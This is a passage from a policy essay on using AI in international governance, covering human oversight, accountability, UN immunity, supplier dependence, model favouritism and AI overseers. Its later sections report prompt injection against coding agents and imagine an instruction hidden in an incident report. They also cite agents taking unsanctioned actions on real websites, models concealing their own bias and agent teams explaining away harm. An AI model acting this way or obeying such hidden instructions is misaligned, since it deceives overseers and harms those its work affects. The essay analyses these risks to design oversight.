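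*Counting the Bandages* (2026) used this method on short financial reports, each with either no mistake or one wrong figure, such as a figure from an earlier period. The reviewer was an AI model, so the results are not direct evidence about people.

Green reports that some agencies require staff to justify an override in writing and get a supervisor's approval. The effect of requiring written reasons is uncertain, and Green lists this practice among those that researchers should evaluate. Asking for reasons only when someone overrules the system may encourage people to agree with it because that is easier. It would be better to require reasons for a random sample of all decisions, including those that follow the AI's advice.

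Audits of overrule rates are easy to carry out, but their results can easily be misread. In the original example, a perfect reviewer would overrule only the 10% of outputs that are wrong. The actual reviewer overrules 50 wrong outputs and 54 correct ones in every 1,000, a rate of 10.4%. An auditor who looked only at the rate would think the reviewer was almost perfect, although more than half of the overrules were mistakes. Most of the radiologists' overrules were correct, although their rate of 2% might look like rubber-stamping.

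Auditors therefore need to check a sample of both overruled and accepted outputs, and tell reviewers how well they judged them. Shaw and Nave found that people were far more likely to reject wrong advice when they had incentives to be accurate and got immediate feedback on each answer, according to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026). Reviewers can get immediate feedback when they sort submissions or incident reports, but a minister may wait ten years to learn whether a treaty worked.

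Green proposes testing human oversight before relying on it. An agency would have to publish a justification for using an algorithm, with evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and get approval through a public review. A secretariat could test oversight of the ranking tool on a few hundred old incident reports whose seriousness is now clear. One group of officials would rank the reports without the tool, another would rank them with it, and the tool would rank them on its own. If the officials with the tool missed more serious incidents than the tool did on its own, member states would know that the officials' review of the tool's rankings needed changing before they adopted it.

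## Who answers when AI-assisted governance goes wrong?

Testing how well officials review an AI system's work would reduce mistakes but not eliminate them. Sooner or later an international body that uses AI will circulate a report that is wrong and harms someone. Jia and Wang say that humans would remain "fully accountable". Whether that is true depends on who could make those humans explain themselves and what would happen if the explanation was poor.

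### What accountability requires

Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain their conduct, the forum can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. If any of these elements is missing, Bovens does not count the relationship as accountability. The actor can be one official or a whole organisation, and the forum can be a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist.

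The consequences can be informal. Many ombudsmen can't punish anyone, but Bovens still counts them as forums because their findings can lead a parliament to put pressure on a minister. Transparency alone is not enough for accountability. A secretariat could publish every warning its AI system produced and still leave a wrongly accused company with nobody to complain to. Accountability comes after a decision, so consultation beforehand doesn't count either.

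Finding the right actor is often difficult because many people and committees shape a policy, and those people may have left before anything goes wrong. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways for a forum to deal with it. It can hold the organisation to account, or the person at the top. It can hold every member answerable for the whole, which is rarely fair except in small bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution, which is fairest but requires the most investigation.

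### When nobody seems to be at fault

AI could make the problem of many hands worse. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is fairly to blame:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened. (Normative.)
2. The makers and operators of learning machines can't fully predict or control what the machines will do. (Empirical.)
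3. Therefore, some of the harm these machines cause is nobody's responsibility.
4. Society will keep using such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work. (Empirical.)
5. Therefore, morality and law need a new way of dealing with this harm.

One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, and accepted more false alarms in return. A healthy patient wrongly diagnosed with cancer may suffer months of fear and expense. Matthias thinks blaming the programmer would be unjust if everyone knew the program's limits beforehand.

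An early-warning system for AI risks would involve the same compromise. But somebody would have to decide how many false alarms to accept, and that person could be asked to justify the choice even if no one could have predicted a particular false alarm. Matthias also mentions having a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but he rejects this because the cancer program was meant for places with no expert. A secretariat would have experts, so his objection would apply only when the system produced more warnings than they could check.

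The second premise is also weaker for many of today's language models than for the systems that most concerned Matthias, which keep learning while in use. A language model's internal settings usually stay fixed after release, so a secretariat can test the same version it will use. Individual errors remain hard to predict, but a secretariat that knows 5% of the model's warnings are wrong can plan for them.

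Some philosophers don't think harm without blame is a new problem. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare AI to bridges, which occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, according to *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021). Society accepts this risk as long as engineers make it as low as they feasibly can. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people are still arguing about the standard for AI.

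Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that blame is only one kind of responsibility. A public body has a duty to explain its decisions even when nobody did anything wrong. They identify a separate "public accountability gap", which opens when discretion moves from officials to software engineers and data analysts, who often work for private companies. In some American states, for example, contractors could not or would not explain the failures of software that allocated welfare benefits.

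This distinction narrows Matthias's gap. He mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but an organisation can owe an explanation or compensation for harm that no individual could have foreseen. If a laboratory loses a contract because of a false warning, it may care more about getting a correction and compensation than about finding a guilty person.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

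The opposite danger is that the wrong person gets the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people behind it.

Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer the level from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they wrongly thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with a pipe that clogged that morning,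 but had kept the reactor running.

Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error. The operators had made serious mistakes, but the designers who left out the indicator and the managers who ignored the pipe had also made mistakes, and they received much less attention in the early coverage.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road, while a safety driver sat behind the wheel. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, and they also criticised Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was partly at fault, but she was the only person to receive a criminal sentence for a failure that also involved the company.

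Matthias and Elish describe different mistakes, and one false warning could lead to both. Suppose an official has one afternoon to check 400 AI-ranked reports and approves a warning that turns out to be wrong. Newspapers might blame the official, while nobody examines who chose the system, set its threshold for false alarms or allowed only an afternoon for the checks. Green made the same criticism of national oversight rules.

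Elish's argument is a reason to compare how much control each person had with how much blame they receive. Operators can still be responsible, and an official who had a week, access to the evidence and the power to stop the warning would deserve far more blame than one who had an afternoon.

### Building AI that people can answer for

Joanna Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, argues that AI's complexity and autonomy do not prevent people from being held accountable for it. People have held banks and governments to account for centuries, even though those institutions also learn and human brains are harder to inspect than software. A record of who did what and why makes this possible. Bryson notes that after each fatal crash of a driverless car, the public knew within a week what the car had detected and why it had acted as it did.

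Bryson would require developers to record who wrote the code and why, which data and software they used, how they tested the system and how they monitored it after release. They would be liable for any damage the system caused unless they could prove they had taken proper care. This avoids much of Matthias's problem, because a court would only have to ask whether a developer had tested for the kind of error that occurred, not whether it could have predicted that particular error.

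She also insists that AI systems should never be legal persons. Punishment deters people because they suffer when they lose money, status or freedom, and nobody knows how to build an AI system that punishment would deter in the same way. A company could use an AI legal person as "the ultimate shell company", shifting liability to a machine that punishment wouldn't deter.

A language model's records are less complete than Bryson's example of driverless cars might suggest. A log can show which reports the model read, what it wrote and who approved the output, but not necessarily why the model wrote it. Investigators could still answer most questions about a false warning. They could check whether the model had read a report that cleared the laboratory, and rerun the model without a misleading document to see whether the warning changed.

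The bigger difficulty is that Bryson expects local prosecutors, with help from regulators, to do most of the enforcement. This can work for a developer in California but not for a UN secretariat, because national courts usually can't hear a case against the UN.

### International organisations and their immunity

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted articles in 2011 on what happens when an international organisation breaks its obligations. The *2011 Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations* (2011), reproduced by the Centre for International Law, state that an organisation commits a wrongful act if conduct that is legally its own breaches one of its international obligations.

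The first condition would be fairly easy to meet for an AI-assisted report. The acts of an organisation's officials count as its own, even when they exceed their authority or ignore instructions. An "agent" can be any person or entity the organisation has charged with helping to carry out its functions, possibly including a contractor that runs an AI system for it. A secretariat couldn't avoid meeting this condition by showing that an official had skipped a required check. Lawyers wouldn't need to decide whether the AI system itself was an agent, because an official circulated the report.

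The second condition is harder to meet because no general treaty obliges international bodies to issue accurate warnings about AI. However, the articles also cover duties that an organisation owes its members under its own rules, so a body could create this obligation by adopting a rule that its staff must verify accusations before circulating them.

An organisation that commits a wrongful act owes full reparation. It must restore the earlier situation if possible, pay for financial losses that remain, and make up for other injury, for example with an apology. Its member states are not normally responsible merely because they belong to it. They have to help it pay only as far as its rules require.

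The articles have modest legal status. The UN Sixth Committee's *Responsibility of international organizations* records that the General Assembly took note of them without deciding whether to turn them into a treaty, and put them back on its provisional agenda for 2026. According to the international lawyer Gulati, some lawyers thought the Commission shouldn't have written them at all, because there was too little practice to build on. Courts can still cite them as evidence of what the law is.

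Even a clear breach doesn't guarantee a victim somewhere to complain. The UN's 1946 convention on privileges and immunities protects the organization from every form of legal process unless it agrees otherwise. There is good reason for this immunity, because a government could otherwise use its judges to punish inspectors or peacekeepers it disliked. In return, section 29 of the convention requires the UN to provide some other way to settle contract disputes and other disputes "of a private law character".

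#### Cholera in Haiti

The 2010 cholera outbreak in Haiti did not involve AI, but it shows how accountability can fail. The outbreak began in October near a camp of UN peacekeepers who had come from Nepal, where the disease was circulating. Nearly 10,000 people died and about 800,000 fell ill. A UN-appointed panel of experts concluded in 2011 that a confluence of circumstances had caused the outbreak and that no person or group was at fault. In 2013, the same experts wrote that people associated with the camp were the most likely source.

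Lawyers for about 5,000 victims asked the UN for compensation, an apology and investment in clean water. The UN replied in February 2013 that it could not receive the claims, because considering them would mean reviewing political and policy matters. In other words, it did not regard this as a private law dispute. Its agreement with Haiti had provided for a claims commission, but nobody had set one up.

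The victims then sued in New York. They argued that the UN had lost its immunity by failing to offer them another way to settle the dispute. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2015, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2016, holding that the UN's immunity did not depend on it meeting its duty to provide an alternative.

Pressure from outside the courts achieved more. In 2016 Philip Alston, an independent human rights expert who reported to the UN, strongly criticised its refusal to accept responsibility. That December, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologised to Haitians for the UN's role and backed a plan to spend $400 million on fighting cholera and helping victims. The plan relied on voluntary donations, and governments gave only a small fraction of the money.

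The UN was partly accountable by Bovens's test, since journalists and human rights experts questioned it, judged it and damaged its reputation. But the victims waited six years for an apology, and no court ever examined their claims. The expert panel's first conclusion resembles Matthias's responsibility gap, although no machine was involved.

The International Law Commission has begun to address this problem by adopting draft guidelines on first reading on 29 May 2026, according to the University of Vienna's *ILC Guidelines on settlement of dispute to which International Organizations are parties* (2026). Oyarzabal (2026), a member of the Commission, noted that international organisations have far more disputes with private parties than with states, and argued that the Commission should respect both immunity and access to justice.

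The guidelines are a compromise. States are to respect immunity, but organisations should try to settle their disputes with private parties and provide suitable ways of doing so (Fife, 2026, *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties*). This is broader than section 29, which is limited to private law disputes, so the UN's reason for refusing the Haitian claims would carry less weight. However, the guidelines are recommendations, and they ask organisations to try to settle disputes, not to guarantee a settlement.

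### What AI agreements say about human responsibility

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which 193 member states adopted in November 2021, supports Bryson's position. It asks states to ensure that people can always trace ethical and legal responsibility for an AI system to a human being or an existing legal entity, and it opposes giving AI systems legal personality. The Recommendation is not legally binding and does not create a body that can hear complaints.

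The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty that requires its parties to ensure accountability and responsibility when AI damages human rights, democracy or the rule of law. When an AI system significantly affects people's human rights, the parties must also give those people enough information to contest its use and an effective way to complain to the authorities. The treaty covers public authorities and the companies that act for them, but it excludes national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect national security.

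The convention opened for signature in September 2024. It takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, and it binds only those that ratify. Even then, it governs what states do at home or through their own agencies. It gives nobody a way to complain about a UN secretariat, which is not a party.

### Example: a false warning about a laboratory

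Suppose AI agents break into hospital computers in three countries. An international secretariat uses an AI system, supplied by a private developer, to compare the incident reports. The system names a university laboratory in a fourth country as the probable source. It rates this as 70% likely but leaves the figure out of its one-page summary. A duty officer spends 20 minutes reading the summary and approves it, and the secretariat sends it to 40 member states.

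Two of them act within a day. One bars its companies from renting computing power to the laboratory, and the other cancels a €3 million research contract. Three weeks later, investigators discover that criminals stole a password from the laboratory and used its account to hide where the attack came from.

The duty officer is an obvious moral crumple zone. Yet the officer never saw the 70% figure, and the developer, the secretariat and the two states all had more control over parts of what happened:

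| Party | What it owes | Who can question it now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its test results and logs, and a repair of the summary tool | The secretariat, through their contract | The laboratory has no contract with the developer |
| Secretariat | A correction to all 40 states, an explanation, an apology and a share of the compensation | Its member states | The laboratory can't take it to court |
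| The two states | Their reasons for acting, an end to the measures, and compensation if they acted unlawfully | Their own parliaments and courts | Courts may defer to governments on security, and the evidence may be secret |

The developer's responsibility depends on what it knew. If it had tested the summaries and found that they often left out uncertainty, it should have fixed the problem or warned the secretariat. If the secretariat had asked for short summaries without figures, it would bear more of the fault. Contracts with the UN normally send disputes to arbitration, so the secretariat could hold the developer to account in private without the laboratory finding out. The laboratory could sue the developer in a national court, but it would probably struggle to show that a software supplier owed it a duty of care.

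The secretariat's officials could face discipline. If the secretariat belonged to the UN, the officer who approved the warning could appeal a disciplinary measure they thought unfair to the UN's internal tribunal. The laboratory harmed by the warning could not bring a case there, because the tribunal is open only to staff.

The laboratory's government could take up the case. If it belonged to the organisation, it could demand an explanation in the governing body and might persuade other members to order a correction. But it might stay silent if it disliked the university or wanted a favour from the secretariat. Even a willing government couldn't sue the organisation at the International Court of Justice, which decides disputes only between states.

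The two states can't transfer their responsibility to the secretariat, because its warning only gave them information and they chose how to respond. The International Law Commission similarly says in its commentary on state responsibility that a state that takes countermeasures on the basis of a mistaken assessment does so at its own risk. Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful steps that a state may take against another state that has wronged it. However, cancelling a contract may not be unlawful under international law, so the laboratory might have only the remedies in the contract.

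Under the 2011 articles, an organisation that assists a state's wrongful act is responsible only if it knew the circumstances of that act. Such knowledge would be hard to prove if the secretariat believed its own warning and didn't know how governments would react.

The most serious gap is therefore between the laboratory and the secretariat. A laboratory harmed by a false warning can identify the secretariat as responsible but has no forum in which to question it. The same immunity would cover a warning written entirely by humans, but AI makes the gap more important. A secretariat that could issue ten times as many warnings would make more false accusations even if each warning was somewhat more accurate, and the developer of its AI system would be one more party able to blame the others.

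### Repairing the gap

Five reforms would each supply part of what Bovens's test requires:

| Reform | What it adds | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| A named responsible official | A clear actor | The official may take the blame for everyone else |
| Published logs | Material for an explanation | Nobody has to read or judge it |
| A right of reply | Questions and evidence from the accused | The secretariat still judges its own work |
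| Independent review | A forum | The secretariat might ignore its findings |
| Compensation | A consequence | Payment could replace an explanation |

It would be fairer for the named official to be the senior manager who selected the system and set the time allowed for checks, rather than the duty officer, because the manager could have prevented the mistake. The manager would need the power to suspend the system and a budget for testing it. Otherwise, the post would only shift the blame to a more senior person who also had too little control over the system. Individual staff could still answer for their own misconduct, such as approving a warning without reading it.

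Logs would be easy to keep, but publishing them in full might reveal confidential reports or show attackers how to frame someone else. A secretariat could give reviewers the complete log and publish a short record of each warning, listing the model's version, its stated confidence, the approving official and any later correction. In the example, even the short record would have shown the missing 70%.

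A right of reply could have prevented the harm, since the laboratory might have found the stolen password within a day or two. The secretariat could send the technical warning immediately and hold back the suspect's name for 48 hours. This would answer the usual objection that an early warning can't wait, because hospitals need to know at once how the agents break in but can protect their computers without knowing who sent them. The secretariat would need exceptions for cases where naming the source is the only way to stop an attack, and for suspects who would use the time to destroy evidence.

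Independent review is the most important of the five because only it creates a forum for the laboratory. UN sanctions provide a useful precedent. The Security Council keeps a list of people and companies that it links to al-Qaida and the Islamic State, and states must freeze their assets. For years, people on the list had no independent body to hear them. In 2008 the European Union's highest court annulled the EU's measures against one of them, Yassin Kadi, partly because he had never had a chance to answer the evidence.

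The Security Council created an ombudsperson the following year to examine requests for removal. Since 2011, a name that the ombudsperson recommends removing comes off the list after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee agrees to keep it or the matter goes to the Council. This power is much stronger than advice, and it didn't require the UN to give up its immunity. A reviewer of AI-assisted warnings could have a similar power, so that a correction would go to every recipient unless the member states jointly decided against it. The reviewer would also need technical staff and access to the developer's logs. The secretariat should secure that access in its contract before buying the system.

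The Kadi case also shows that courts can help indirectly. The judges could review what European institutions had done on the Security Council's instructions, even though they could not overrule the Council itself. The laboratory might likewise get a national court to examine the decision to block its access to computing power, which could make public some of the evidence behind the warning.

Compensation needs a reliable source of money. Voluntary donations can fall far short of what was promised, as they did for Haiti's cholera victims. Suppose a secretariat names 200 suspected sources a year, 5% of them wrongly, and each wrong accusation causes an average loss of €1 million. A fund would need about €10 million a year, or €250,000 from each of the 40 member states. A cap on each claim would make the cost more predictable, but the worst-affected victims would not be fully compensated.

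Partners in an international project sometimes agree not to claim against each other, as those on the International Space Station do through a cross-waiver of liability (Völkerrechtsblog, *Should AI Be Organized?*, 2026). Member states could sensibly waive claims against each other over honest mistakes in shared warnings, since all of them benefit from the system. Extending the waiver to the laboratory, which never agreed to bear the risk, would be unfair.

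A fund would also help with a problem that stronger accountability could create. Officials who were blamed for false accusations but not for missed dangers would issue too few warnings. Suppose that, after the laboratory has replied, the evidence still suggests a 60% chance that it is the source. Naming the laboratory would prevent €20 million of harm if it is the source and cost it €3 million if it is not. The expected benefit is €12 million and the expected cost is €1.2 million, so the secretariat should probably name it. But an official who would be blamed only for a false accusation has a strong reason to stay silent.

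Reviewers should examine missed warnings as well as false ones, and judge officials by whether they followed a sound procedure rather than by the outcome of a single case. A compensation fund could pay a laboratory harmed by a false warning without anyone having to prove fault. Matthias mentions taxation and insurance as ways for society to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, and a fund would do the same for false warnings. Any payment should come with a public correction and an explanation, because the laboratory also needs other universities and governments to know that it did nothing wrong.

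## Whose AI would do the work, and can it be trusted to oversee AI?

The secretariat that wrongly named a laboratory had bought its AI system from a private developer, as nearly every international body would have to. Relying on a supplier would be risky even if its AI never made a mistake, because the supplier or its government could influence or withdraw the system. A separate problem is that an AI system could be too unreliable to oversee other AI, whoever built it.

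### Few suppliers

In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China had 15% and all other countries shared 10%, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13.

The panel found that most UN member states depend on systems they can't build, inspect or audit. The developer of a proprietary model keeps its weights (the numbers the model learned in training) secret. A government that disliked an AI summary of its incident report could complain about the wording but would have no way to find out what caused it.

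A supplier's government can also cut off access. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce made Anthropic disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide for 18 days. A monitoring system that used one of these models to process 1,000 news events a day would have fallen 18,000 events behind, unless its operators had already tested a replacement.

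### A monitor that runs on OpenAI's models

The OECD's incident monitor, which ran on OpenAI's models as of 2025, may have to classify incidents that involve OpenAI. A model biased toward its maker could discard an incident, downgrade it to a hazard or write a milder summary.

There is no evidence that this has happened. The AI-generated text of one OECD entry, *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026), names OpenAI first among four companies whose models often refused to criticise authoritarian leaders. But published entries can't settle the question, because a biased model could do most of its damage through its choice of which events to discard. The OECD could check by having people, or another company's model, compare the discarded events about OpenAI with those about its competitors.

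### Do models favour their makers?

Some AI models favour the company that made them, usually by a small amount. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Other AI models then scored how favourable each answer was. In the table, 0 means that a company's models treated bad news about it the same as bad news about the other companies, and 1 would be the greatest possible favouritism.

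| Company | Favouritism towards itself |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 |
| Meta | −0.003 |
| Google | −0.011 |

The last three results are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even a shift as small as OpenAI's 0.036 can matter near a threshold. Suppose a monitor scores the seriousness of events from 0 to 100, with scores evenly spread, and publishes everything above 50. If a shift of the same size lowered the scores of OpenAI's own incidents by 3.6 points, the monitor would omit about 7% of those it should have published, and nobody could detect this by reading individual entries.

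Discussing a news story is a different task from classifying one, so the real effect on a monitor could be larger or smaller. The newest model was the least partial at each of the four companies whose models showed favouritism. Finke and Casper note that this could be due to progress, coincidence, or newer models being better at recognising tests.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a different method. The researchers asked models how likely the "AI bubble" was to pop, and mentioned that the user might invest in a particular company. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. The Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely disclosed that their estimates were biased, so a secretariat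 can't rely on a model to report its own bias.

Names seem to cause much of the problem. Betley and colleagues also had AI agents grade answers from a single model that were labelled as coming from several. Anthropic's agent gave higher scores to answers labelled as Claude's than to those labelled as GPT-4o's, and OpenAI's agent did the reverse on one of two sets of questions. The name a model is given for itself matters too. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models told they were a fictional system preferred the fictional company that had supposedly trained it.

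The favouritism may disappear when company names are removed. The models that scored answers for Finke and Casper weren't told which company's model had written them, and they showed no partiality. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) likewise found no detectable preference among models for their own writing over other models' writing. Removing company names from files is therefore an easy precaution, although a model could still recognise a famous incident from its details.

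The same work found that models share a preference for AI-written text in general. An AI system that reads 1,500 submissions might therefore unfairly favour those that companies drafted with AI over one that a small ministry wrote itself.

### Do models favour their home country?

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) found that models from different regions judged political figures differently. Later research suggests that a model's origin affects its biases but is a poor predictor of any particular one.

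In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) had two American and two Chinese models write about 60 political issues. The American models tended to be more critical of China, and the Chinese models more critical of the United States. The language of the request had a slightly larger effect than the model's origin. GPT-4o-mini, an American model, was entirely positive about China-related issues in 6% of its English texts and 22% of its Chinese ones. English and Chinese are both official UN languages, so two delegates using the same system in different languages could get noticeably different briefings.

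Origin had a much larger effect on questions that the Chinese government considers sensitive. For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When the questions were in Chinese, DeepSeek refused to answer about 36% of them and GPT-4o refused none. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. Pan and Xu think that regulation may be an important cause, but their comparison can't prove it.

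A government can also influence models it doesn't regulate. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found material scripted by the Chinese state in training data. Commercial models gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across many countries, models were also more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom, although this is only a correlation.

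In other tests, models did not always favor their own country. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), the Russian model GigaChat-Max preferred the American view of historical disputes to the Soviet one in 64% of cases. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 American and 12 Chinese models on requests for help with gaining power or taking it from others. Both groups refused requests to weaken the American side slightly less often than requests to weaken the Chinese side, with a difference of at most 1.7 percentage points.

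Several of these studies used models that are now old, and none tested models on incident reports or treaty drafts. A secretariat would need to test a model on its own documents, in every language the secretariat works in.

### The dispute over the UN panel's independence

Human experts also have employers and funders. Tucker and colleagues argue that the UN panel hasn't shown that it is independent of either companies or governments. The panel's first report lists its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth) but leaves out how much each gave and on what conditions. It also includes no declarations of the members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that these omissions aren't evidence of capture.

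They also criticise the panel for basing its claims about what AI can do heavily on results from developers and organisations close to them, even though it warns that developers assess the safety of their own systems. An AI system that summarised the same literature would have the same problem, even if it had no bias of its own.

Other scientific bodies differ in how openly they handle conflicts of interest. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The UN's climate panel keeps declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the AI panel to publish individual declarations and set up a committee that can exclude members from topics where they have a conflict. They also want donors to pay into a common pool, so that no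 single government funds a particular piece of work.

The critics disclose their own connections, so readers can take them into account. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism, has received money from the Omidyar Network.

A secretariat could publish a similar declaration for each AI model it uses, listing the maker, the price or discount, the instructions and the results of any tests for favouritism. Excluding a model from a case is easier than excluding a colleague, since the secretariat could send every incident involving OpenAI to another company's model. Excluding a model because of its country would be much harder, since companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading ones.

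### No guarantee that agents follow instructions

An impartial AI system can still be unreliable. The UN panel found "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will not violate instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do. This applies equally to agents that would oversee other AI systems.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes how AI agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in July 2026, with no known harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions Claude took on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, with minimal impact. Neither gives a failure rate for an agent that sorts incident reports, but the incidents are a good reason to restrict what such an agent can do, much as a treaty inspector might be limited to answering yes or no. An agent that ranks reports,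 for example, doesn't need to be able to send warnings to 40 governments.

Outsiders can also exploit an overseer's weaknesses. The panel cites research in which attackers hid instructions in material that AI coding agents read, such as software documentation. The attackers got widely used agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. A company under investigation could similarly try hiding an instruction in its incident report for the AI system to rate the incident as minor.

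### Why shared errors are worse than random ones

Suppose a company's AI agent makes 100 dangerous mistakes, and an AI overseer misses 10% of mistakes at random. The overseer catches 90, and a second independent check brings the total to 99.

Now suppose the overseer runs on the same model as the agent, and 60 of the agent's 100 mistakes happened because that model doesn't detect a certain kind of danger. The overseer misses all 60 for the same reason. It catches 90% of the other 40, or 36. A second check raises the total only to about 40, because it misses the same 60.

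Shared errors are also harder to discover. If the secretariat tested the overseer with ordinary mistakes, it would measure a catch rate of 90% and have no reason to expect 36%. Random errors tend to cancel out over a year, while a shared bias pushes every decision in the same direction. An attacker who finds a shared weakness can also use it repeatedly.

Buying the overseer from another company reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk that it will make the same mistakes as the AI it oversees. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often different models make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI judge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. This is awkward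 for governments, because they are likely to rely more on AI oversight as models improve.

The same problem could affect governments that each use AI on their own. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) warns that when many people consult the same few models, the number of independent opinions among them can fall to the number of models, perhaps three to five. If 193 delegations checked a draft treaty with the same four models, their agreement that it had no loopholes would be much weaker evidence than it seemed.

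### When a team of agents does the work

A secretariat would probably divide a large job among several agents. One might collect reports, another rate their severity and a third write the warning. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that such teams can act less safely than a single agent running on the same model.

In one experiment, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Some runs used one agent, and others used a project manager with eight coders.

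With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software caught sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap between the team and the single agent was 3 points with the same model, the smallest of the five. A secretariat therefore can't assume that a team that is safe on one task will be safe on another.

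Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others who could also deal with it. Agents in teams tested the finished software less often. When they found harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. Three behaviours (testing the software, discovering harm and trying to fix it) accounted for 84% of the gap, but for much less on the news task. In the laboratory example, the 70% confidence figure could disappear in the same way if each agent did its own part correctly but none checked the final warning.

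Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The best remedy was to have the project manager write a safety document for the whole team and to make one agent the safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so other companies' agents may respond differently.

A safety lead makes a team less likely to neglect a problem it could have noticed. It doesn't help with a danger that the model can't recognise, because the lead runs on the same model as the rest of the team. A secretariat could give the lead's job to another company's model or to a person.

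### Comparing the remedies

#### Several models from rival states

Finke and Casper suggest that journalists and researchers use AI from more than one company, or none, for politically sensitive work. A secretariat could have an American and a Chinese model separately rate the same 400 incident reports. If the models disagreed on 40, an official could read those in ten hours instead of reading all 400 in 100 hours.

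This should be good at catching favouritism towards a maker, because the two models have different makers. It should also expose some national biases. It is much less likely to catch errors that both models share, and the American and Chinese models in PowerBench leaned the same way. The official should therefore also read a random sample of the 360 reports on which the models agreed. Reading 36 of them would take another nine hours.

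#### An open-weight model that the secretariat runs

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can run it on their own computers. If the secretariat ran such a model itself, confidential reports could stay inside the secretariat, and no supplier or government could withdraw the model. The secretariat could also keep the same version for years, so earlier test results would stay valid.

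But published weights don't show what influenced the model. Waight and colleagues further trained an open-weight model on Chinese state-coordinated media, and its answers about China's political institutions and leaders became more positive. Someone with only the finished weights would struggle to trace this change to its source. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes many countries as choosing between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones. A secretariat that chose a Chinese model would no longer need American permission, but it would depend on Chinese training decisions and need its own chips and engineers.

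#### A jointly built model

The UN panel thinks that coalitions of countries may have to pool their data, computing power and staff to develop AI. Chatham House mentions European, Brazilian and African projects that could be starting points. No single country would control a joint model, but countries outside the United States and China have only 10% of the computing power for building one. If those two countries joined, all the partners would have to agree on the training data, including whether to use state media.

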